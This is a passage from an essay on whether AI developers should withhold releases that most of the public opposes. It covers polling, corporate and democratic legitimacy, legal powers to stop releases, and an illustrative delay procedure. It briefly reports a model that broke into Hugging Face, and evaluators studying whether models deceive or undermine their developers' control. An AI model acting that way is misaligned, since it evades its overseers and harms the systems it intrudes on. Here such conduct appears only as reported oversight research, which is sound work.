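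Slovic later replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), written with Kahan and other colleagues. They argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how a society should live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They admit that the best argument for Sunstein's approach may be that hiding it spares the law a divisive fight over culture, but they still prefer procedures that are rational and also respect people's different outlooks.

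Defenders of the evidence view can accept much of this. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that setting priorities isn't purely technical. A developer can record who gets hurt, whether those people chose the risk and how bad the worst case would be, and give extra weight to harm to bystanders. After that, the level of public fear adds little.

The public's desire for control is harder to reconcile with a standard based only on evidence of harm. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and that people who have ridden in a driverless car want this just as much as people who haven't. If the demand came from unfamiliarity, it should be weaker among riders. A good crash record doesn't address the concern of someone who accepts that the cars are safe but still wants a say in their use.

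### Developers choose the tests and profit from the results

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other robotaxi companies don't, which according to IIHS makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. A rule that required developers to stop only when evidence showed harm would favour the companies that measure least and give developers a reason not to collect that evidence.

One reply is that evidence doesn't have to come from the developer, as the IIHS study shows. But that study was possible only because federal rules required crash reports and Waymo volunteered the rest. Its researchers also warn that reading every report by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow. A better reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company with no data can't release the system. This is reasonable when a system endangers bystanders, but it gives up part of the original position,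 because the developer now needs evidence of safety before release. It will also delay some useful systems for studies that find nothing wrong.

Even honest testers must decide how much evidence is enough. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes helped end the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise, though such events may not represent the technology's overall record. A single crash is almost no evidence of the crash rate, but it can expose a fault that every car in the fleet shares, and a company would then be right to stop.

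### Harms that nobody tested for

Testers find the problems they think to look for, and sometimes they misjudge even those. Waymo's cars still drove into roadworks after the company had fixed their freeway software once, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. The usual answer is to release a system gradually and watch for incidents. This works well for cars because a crash leaves damage and often a police report. But if a teenager slowly stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, there may be no incident to record.

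The evidence view has to allow that public concern can help. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems. They also don't count it as a cascade when many people notice a danger independently. If parents who have never met describe the same change in their children, they give the developer information that its weapons and hacking tests could not have produced. The developer can't answer them by saying there is no evidence of harm, because nobody has looked for it.

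## The case that governments should decide, not companies

People who want governments to decide think a developer shouldn't make the final decision itself, even if it first looks for public agreement or evidence of harm. They argue that if most of the public oppose a model, the public should persuade legislators to restrict it. In their view, a company that withholds a lawful product because of a poll has taken on a public role that nobody gave it.

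### Executives who act like governments

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument in his 1970 magazine essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He wrote that an executive works for the company's owners and should usually earn them as much as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for a social goal is spending other people's money, because shareholders earn less, customers pay more or employees take lower wages. Friedman compared this to a tax, because the executive decides how much to take from these people and how to spend it. In a democracy, he argued, those decisions belong to elected officials.

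Suppose a model would earn $300 million a month, and the chief executive withholds it for two months because 60% of the public object to it in a poll. Friedman would object that nobody elected the chief executive to spend $600 million on calming the public. He also suspected that people turn to companies for social change because they have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens. That doesn't fit this case well, because the objectors are already a majority, at least in the poll.

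Friedman's argument allows a company to delay a release that would drive away customers or bring expensive lawsuits, since that is ordinary management. He objected only to delays that lose the owners money overall.

The comparison with a tax is also doubtful when a model endangers bystanders. A company that withholds such a model is declining to make money at other people's risk, which is different from spending its owners' money on a public project. Friedman might have rejected this distinction, because he objected to companies cutting pollution further than the law or their own interests required. But his position is easiest to accept where a legislature has set a limit on pollution. Without a limit, a factory can profit while its pollution harms neighbours whose elected representatives never agreed to it.

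The objection that nobody elected the chief executive applies to releasing the model as well as to delaying it. Friedman's defenders can reply that a company needs no mandate to do what the law allows, but the law also allows the company to wait. That leaves the shareholders' complaint about their money, which is a matter for company law.

### Himmelreich's objections to public participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made a more recent argument in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, including decisions about deployment, and he gives five reasons:

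- Governments need democratic legitimacy because of the kind of power they hold over people. The case for democratising AI doesn't show that AI creates the same need.
- Public participation in decisions about AI duplicates the work of institutions that already exist.
- It uses a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
- Participants can overlook moral problems, so a popular process can produce bad decisions.
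- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, for example, they need someone to enforce discrimination law, and a vote on the tool may not help them.

Himmelreich is not arguing against democracy. He wants the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions to become more democratic.

His objection about cost is weak against polls, which are cheap and take each person only a few minutes. His worry about oversights is stronger, because people answering a poll rarely hear from those the model would help. The claim that participation is redundant gives a company good reason to leave the matter to a regulator only in countries where a regulator can stop a release.

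### What a law adds to a company's decision

An election gives every voter one vote, while a company hears mostly from customers, investors and whoever complains loudest. A well-run poll also counts people equally, so equal weight alone doesn't favour elections over polls. But people who answer a poll don't have to live with a policy based on their answers. An elected government has to weigh the fear of a model against everything else voters want, and voters can remove it if it chooses badly.

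A law can also bind every company at once. If one developer withholds a voice-cloning tool, people can still get fake calls made with a rival's tool. Companies cannot safely agree among themselves to wait, because AI users are already suing the leading platforms under antitrust law over their collaboration (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Finally, courts can review what a government does. A developer that thinks a ban is unlawful can make the regulator defend it before a judge. This is a form of contestability, which means that outsiders can challenge a decision and oblige the decider to respond. Someone who merely thinks a company was wrong to release or withhold a lawful model usually can't challenge that decision in court.

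### Legal powers to stop a release

The European Union has the clearest powers. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority, but a model's unpopularity is not a breach. Public concern can prompt the Commission to investigate, but it then needs a legal ground to act.

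The United States has a voluntary federal review. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a system with these steps:

1. The government tests how good a model is at cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
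3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order forbids using this system to create a compulsory licence or approval. Developers that stay out face no penalty but may find it harder to win government contracts (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The tests cover only hacking, so, like the companies' own tests, they miss concerns such as children's attachment to chatbots.

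On 29 September, six technology companies also signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. None of this lets the federal government stop an unpopular model.

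The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

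The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how regulators read "broad range", that might include models already on sale. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders defended the bill by saying that the public, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. The bill would apply that principle through a regulator with expert advisers, which is closer to Himmelreich's proposal than to a referendum.

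### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

States can act without Congress. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The order he requested would stop the company from developing, not just releasing, any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, describing it as safe, or designing it to prolong conversations.

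Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Its executives had called for governments to act on AI safety, and he claims in his motion that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that it had already paused training and said it would resume only with further safeguards. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* that the company had also just scrapped a planned release.

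The motion is part of a lawsuit Uthmeier filed in June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the consumer law behind the motion applies only within Florida, so an order might not apply to engineers elsewhere. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction only as a request.

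Other states have also turned to the courts. Eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users.

These lawsuits turn public worry into claims that a judge can test and OpenAI can answer. But Florida's motion also raises a problem for people who want governments to decide, because governments disagree. The state is asking for a halt to development even though the president opposes one, and its voters are a small share of the people who use OpenAI's models.

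### When an elected government refuses to act

The view that governments should decide is hardest to defend when most voters tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down and the government they elected refuses, as Trump's did in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with his concerns. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called the companies' concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

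The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, without saying what kind, and denied that he was playing down the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States.

Trump's refusal may be the democratic answer. Americans elected him, and they can vote against his party if they dislike his policy. He also cited the race with China, which people may not have in mind when a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast. If so, a company that follows the poll is putting survey results ahead of an elected president's decision.

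But an election is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because each voter has one vote to cover taxes, immigration, war and everything else. Someone can dislike Trump's AI policy and still prefer him to his opponent. People in other countries had no vote, though many will use the model or live with its effects. The Straits Times describes Congress as divided and inactive, so the lack of a restriction doesn't mean Congress considered one and rejected it.

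On the other reading, the refusal leaves the developer's duty in place, because being allowed to release a model doesn't oblige a developer to release it. Trump's allies made the same point. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told AI executives that he would support them if they slowed down and that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Johnson wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety. So even someone who believes governments should decide has to accept that this government left much of the decision to the companies.

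This second reading is more convincing for the release of a single model. A company that withholds one product breaks no law and leaves its rivals free to compete with China. The democratic objection would be stronger if every leading developer stopped at once, because together they would impose the slowdown that the president had refused.

However, the company's remaining duty is to avoid endangering people, which doesn't mean it must obey polls. Sacks was addressing executives who were frightened by what they saw in their own laboratories. He wasn't telling them that public dislike was a reason to withhold a model they believed was safe.

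### What directors may lawfully do

Directors who delay a model may worry that shareholders will sue them for the lost profit. In the United States, such a suit would usually fail. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, so a judge will normally uphold the decision to delay even if the judge thinks it was a mistake.

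*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how far this goes. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights for night games, which the shareholder believed would sell more tickets. Wrigley allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The Illinois court rejected the suit, noting that a declining neighbourhood could hurt the team too. Directors of AI companies could similarly argue that a hated product would drive away customers and staff. Sacks gave them another argument when he warned that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

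Directors' legal protection has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the site's public-service culture. A Delaware court ruled against them, holding that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. Directors who delay a deployment should therefore be able to explain how the delay serves the company.

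OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom because both are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters include a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. The directors could openly delay a model for the public's sake, but they could also release it over the public's objections and say they had weighed those objections, and members of the public would have no right to sue.

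OpenAI accepted stricter terms in its 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The agreements make it easier for OpenAI to withhold a model when people object to its dangers, but they don't clearly cover objections about job losses.

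A stock market listing makes some lawsuits easier, though it doesn't change the business judgment rule or a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over how directors balanced these interests. Once the company lists, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would cost $20 billion, so a listing allows far more investors to sue, including any who think the company released a model too soon.

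A listed company also owes stricter duties to its investors. An executive who promises investors a launch date while secretly planning a delay could face a claim for securities fraud. A falling share price can also put pressure on directors, even when the law protects them. Altman told *Fortune* in September that he would put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which suggests he expects caution to be harder once the company has public shareholders.

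## The case for a limited delay while the concern is examined

On the middle view, a developer that learns most people object to a system should review their objections and publish an answer. If the harm they fear is serious or hard to reverse, the developer should also delay the release for a short, fixed time during the review. After the review, the developer decides for itself and may release the system even if most people still dislike it.

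Supporters of this view agree with Hansson that a developer owes a justification to the people it exposes to risk. They also accept that fear can spread without new evidence, so they treat mass concern as a reason to start an inquiry and give the findings more weight than the concern.

A developer could instead release the system and review it at the same time. Suppose an eight-week delay would cost a company and its users $40 million, and there is a 2% chance that the review would prevent a fault from doing $5 billion of damage. The delay would prevent $100 million of damage on average, which is more than it would cost. But if the company could repair the fault soon after release, limiting the damage to $200 million, the delay would prevent only $4 million on average, and the company should release the system. Nobody would know the real odds this precisely, but the example shows why supporters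 reserve delay for harm that is very large or permanent.

Public concern matters here because it can raise the 2%, though concern that spreads mainly through repetition (an availability cascade) would raise it much less than independent reports of an untested danger.

### What outsiders need to challenge a release

A review also gives people a way to dispute the company's decision. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people will always disagree about what the public interest requires, so a company's decisions about AI should stay open to challenge. They don't propose delaying releases. They set out three requirements for contestability:

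- **The ability to organise.** Most appeal procedures deal with one person's complaint about one decision, such as a deleted post. A parent can report a disturbing chatbot conversation but usually can't join other parents in a formal challenge to the product. Cohen and Suzor want groups to qualify under objective criteria, without having to wait for the company's invitation.
- **Separation of powers.** The people who check a decision need some independence from the people who make it. In one of their examples, a drug company's production manager can't overrule a bad quality-control result unless the chief executive signs off. Checkers also need protection from dismissal.
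- **Independent information.** Outsiders can't judge a product if the company is the only source of facts about it. Possible remedies include auditors who sell the company no other services, public databases of incidents and a right to request company documents.

Cohen and Suzor also discuss OpenAI's crisis in late 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back under pressure from staff and investors. The board had the power to remove him, but it didn't explain its reasons clearly, and outsiders thought the decision was arbitrary. A committee that held back a popular product without explanation could lose support in the same way.

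### Consultation that the company controls

Companies have consulted the public, but Cohen and Suzor doubt that this gives people much power when the company runs the process. The company chooses the participants and the questions, can leave out any subject that threatens its commercial plans, and decides afterwards which recommendations are feasible. Research they cite found that commercial AI labs tend to ask for quick comments on narrow matters and seldom involve the public when deciding what to build.

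Three companies have run prominent exercises in public participation. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude's "constitution", a written set of principles for how Claude should behave. Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research on democratic ways to govern AI. As Cohen and Suzor describe them, none of these exercises let participants decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's participants voted on Claude's behaviour, which doesn't help someone who thinks the company shouldn't sell a product at all.

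A poll about the release itself would have a different weakness. Cohen and Suzor warn that a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a small group. For example, most people might like a telephone assistant even if it cuts off callers who stammer.

### Two earlier delays

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a review of this kind in 1976 over recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that at a hearing he asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how it would feel to have the research in the dean's own home town. The dean admitted some sympathy with Vellucci's position.

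The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of laboratory containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time. Two later histories, *Asilomar Goes Underground* and *A Controversy On Tape*, describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, and the second gives its length as six months.

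The council also set up a review board of residents. Some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected that plan, fearing it would create antagonism. None of the nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health. They met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing research at the second-strictest level, under federal guidelines and some extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from two biologists who disagreed about the research, Matthew Meselson and George Wald. Wald, who had encouraged Vellucci's campaign, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". In February the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume, under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. *DNA Panel Hears Advice,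 Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that the city later authorised a standing committee of citizens to oversee the research.

Cambridge largely met Cohen and Suzor's second requirement, because residents studied the risk, elected councillors made the decision and neither group worked for the laboratories. The city could also use its public health powers to forbid the research, whereas nobody can force an AI company to obey a review it set up for itself. The time limit worked less well. The moratorium began in July and was meant to last three months, but the council didn't let the work resume until February. Critics could fairly call that a long wait for slightly stricter rules, although the process won the respect of a leading opponent.

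The other precedent is SPICE, a British project on whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2011 its researchers planned to spray some water from a balloon on a hose about a kilometre long. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) how reviewers in a staged review asked for more public engagement first, and the test was postponed. The water was harmless, but people disagreed about where the research might lead, which a safety test of the balloon could not have settled. The team cancelled the test in 2012, citing a lack of rules for such experiments and concerns about a patent application. If nobody agrees when a delay will end, it can easily become a withdrawal that no reviewer recommended.

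### A procedure for an AI release

A developer could avoid some of these problems by adopting a procedure before anyone objects to a particular product. The time limits below are only illustrations.

1. **Trigger.** Any organised group that describes a specific harm gets a written answer. A delay requires more: representative surveys must show that most adults in a country where the company plans to launch oppose this system, and the harm they fear must be serious or hard to reverse.
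2. **Scope.** Within two weeks, the company publishes a list of the objections and marks the ones that evidence could settle. The delay covers only the product or feature in dispute.
3. **Time limit.** The delay lasts eight weeks. The assessor can ask for one extension of four weeks but must explain publicly why it is necessary.
4. **Independent assessor.** Someone outside the company runs the tests. The team that built the product can't choose the assessor or edit the findings.
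5. **Published reasons.** The company answers every objection, including those it rejects.
6. **Exit test.** Before testing begins, the company states the result that will end the delay. The product must have a real chance of failing.

If the examination finds evidence of harm, that evidence becomes the company's reason to keep holding the product back. The decision is harder if the evidence is still unclear when time runs out. One sensible rule is to let informed adults use the product if they alone bear the risk, and to keep holding it back if it could permanently harm bystanders.

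Some fears are difficult to turn into a test for when the delay should end. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove. A limited delay therefore suits a fear of medical errors much better than a fear of superintelligence.

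### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to sell Wren, an AI voice that phones older people who live alone. It chats with them every morning and reminds them to take their medicine. Two national surveys find that about 60% of adults oppose the launch. They fear that Wren will get a dose wrong, that users will mistake it for a person and that families will stop calling. Many also think that keeping lonely people company is a job for humans.

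A wrong dose could kill someone, so the company delays Wren for eight weeks. Its safety committee hires a university group that studies ageing, which recruits 600 volunteers and gives half of them Wren for six weeks. To pass the exit test, Wren must meet three conditions:

- It makes no dosing mistakes in 10,000 reminders. If Wren really made three or more mistakes per 10,000, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time.
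- After a week, no more than 2% of users think Wren is a person.
- Users' calls with relatives fall by no more than 10% compared with those of the volunteers who don't have Wren.

Wren makes no dosing mistakes, and calls with relatives fall by only 4%. But 9% of users think it is a person. The assessor asks for the extra four weeks, and engineers make Wren introduce itself as an AI at the start of every call. In a new group of volunteers, only 1% think it is a person.

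No trial can settle whether this job belongs to humans. The company replies that adults may choose Wren for themselves, and promises not to sell it to councils that want to replace carers' visits. In a third survey, 52% of adults still oppose the launch. The company may now go ahead, because most of the remaining risk falls on people who choose to use Wren. But six weeks is too short to show how a year of daily calls affects a family, so the company agrees to measure relatives' calls again after six months and pause Wren if those calls have fallen by more than 10%.

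### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now have agreements that could supply the independent assessor for this procedure. Until recently, assessors had less freedom. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders study the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow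 redactions, which METR may question publicly, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI must formally confirm anything they learn from talking to employees before they publish it, unless they can establish it independently.
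- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

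Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

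The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four OpenAI agreements lets an assessor block a release, and that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may get closer to release decisions in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to show it how test results inform them. Because the assessments cover the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards, they wouldn't answer most of the objections to Wren.

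### Reviews that change nothing

Critics of the middle position can argue that a company will hold a review, publish a reassuring report and release the product as planned. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo Research describe similar terms themselves.

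METR's work at Anthropic offers some support for both sides. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review separate from the new programme, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that the details could help other developers go faster. Yet METR was still able to publish the awkward finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

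An exit test makes an empty review easier to spot, since anyone can compare the result with the condition the company set. The company could still set a condition that it knows the product will meet, so the assessor should publish an opinion of the test before it begins. The company could also report how many of its reviews have changed or stopped a product. If none of 20 reviews has done so, people have good reason to think they are for show.

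These measures don't answer Gyges's objection about authority. A company can cancel a voluntary procedure, and may do so when a delay would be most expensive. Cambridge's laboratories couldn't cancel the city's review, and the public could rely on an AI developer's promise to wait only if the developer had a similar legal duty.

### Groups that could trigger reviews at will

The opposite worry is that the procedure would give too much power to people who want to stop AI products. A campaign group, or a rival posing as one, could object to every launch and delay each one by eight weeks. Campaigns can also make concern look larger than it is.

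Cohen and Suzor reply that people will organise whether or not the rules allow for it. When a procedure recognises only individuals, skilled groups still coordinate, but out of sight. They would rather let groups take part openly and use objective criteria to screen out those acting in bad faith. They add that companies already listen most to groups that represent a lot of revenue.

The two-part trigger deals with much of the remaining problem. A small group can demand an answer, which takes the company a few days' work, but it can't impose a delay without persuading most of the public. The company can also refuse to review the same objection twice unless someone brings new evidence. The majority requirement may fail minorities, because people whom a product would seriously harm may never persuade most of the public. If their written complaint describes a serious danger that nobody has tested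 for, the developer should delay the release, however few of them there are.

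## How to tell whether concern is widespread

Someone who holds any of the four positions needs to know whether concern is widespread. Polls are the best evidence of this. In the United States, they show that most adults worry about AI in general, but they reveal much less about whether people want a company to hold back a particular system.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage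 points, so 64% is clearly a majority.

In the same week, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults.

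Any one poll can mislead, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five, all with randomly chosen participants. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

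All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the gap depended on the answers people could choose from. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, without offering a middle answer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 42% were positive and 57% negative. The positive share was probably higher in October because people with mixed feelings, who could choose the middle answer in Pew's survey, had to pick a side in Ipsos's, and not because enthusiasm for AI had more than quadrupled in four months.

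Pollsters get better evidence of change when they repeat the same question. Pew's 52% was up from 37% in 2021, although the wording then was slightly different. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, it found 53%. Between those two polls, the heads of several AI companies publicly warned about their own technology. If people's concern came mostly from repeating those warnings (an availability cascade), it should have risen. The lack of a rise doesn't rule out a slower cascade that began years earlier.

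### How wording changes the answer

Polls about human extinction show how much a question's wording can change the result. Besides Quinnipiac's, three polls in 2026 covered the subject: one by the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026); one by Politico, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*; and the Ipsos survey.

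| Pollster and date | People asked | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | High risk of extinction | 33% |

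The Argument's poll came before the September warnings, which might partly explain its low figure. But Ipsos polled after them, and its figure is still less than half of Quinnipiac's. The answers don't contradict each other, because someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity can reasonably be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

Support for halting AI development varies in the same way. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, including slowing down, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll of 2,051 adults that month, also found that Americans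 wanted to slow development but not stop it. A year earlier, just under two-thirds of the 2,000 adults in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) had backed a pause until advanced AI was proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it had an interest in the result. Campaigners citing public support for a halt can therefore choose a figure from 30% to nearly two-thirds.

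By contrast, the finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast is robust. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, people could say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Even so, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, almost exactly AP-NORC's figure.

### What people would give up for caution

Large majorities favour caution even when pollsters mention a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 of the 1,001 voters surveyed in December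 2025 favoured a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

Support for slowing AI development is lower when people hear what they might gain from speed. In January 2024, the polling company Verasight told people that faster development could improve lives and make economies richer, and that slower development could reduce safety risks. According to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up, and 29% took neither side. The poll is nearly three years old, so the wording may explain only part of the lower support.

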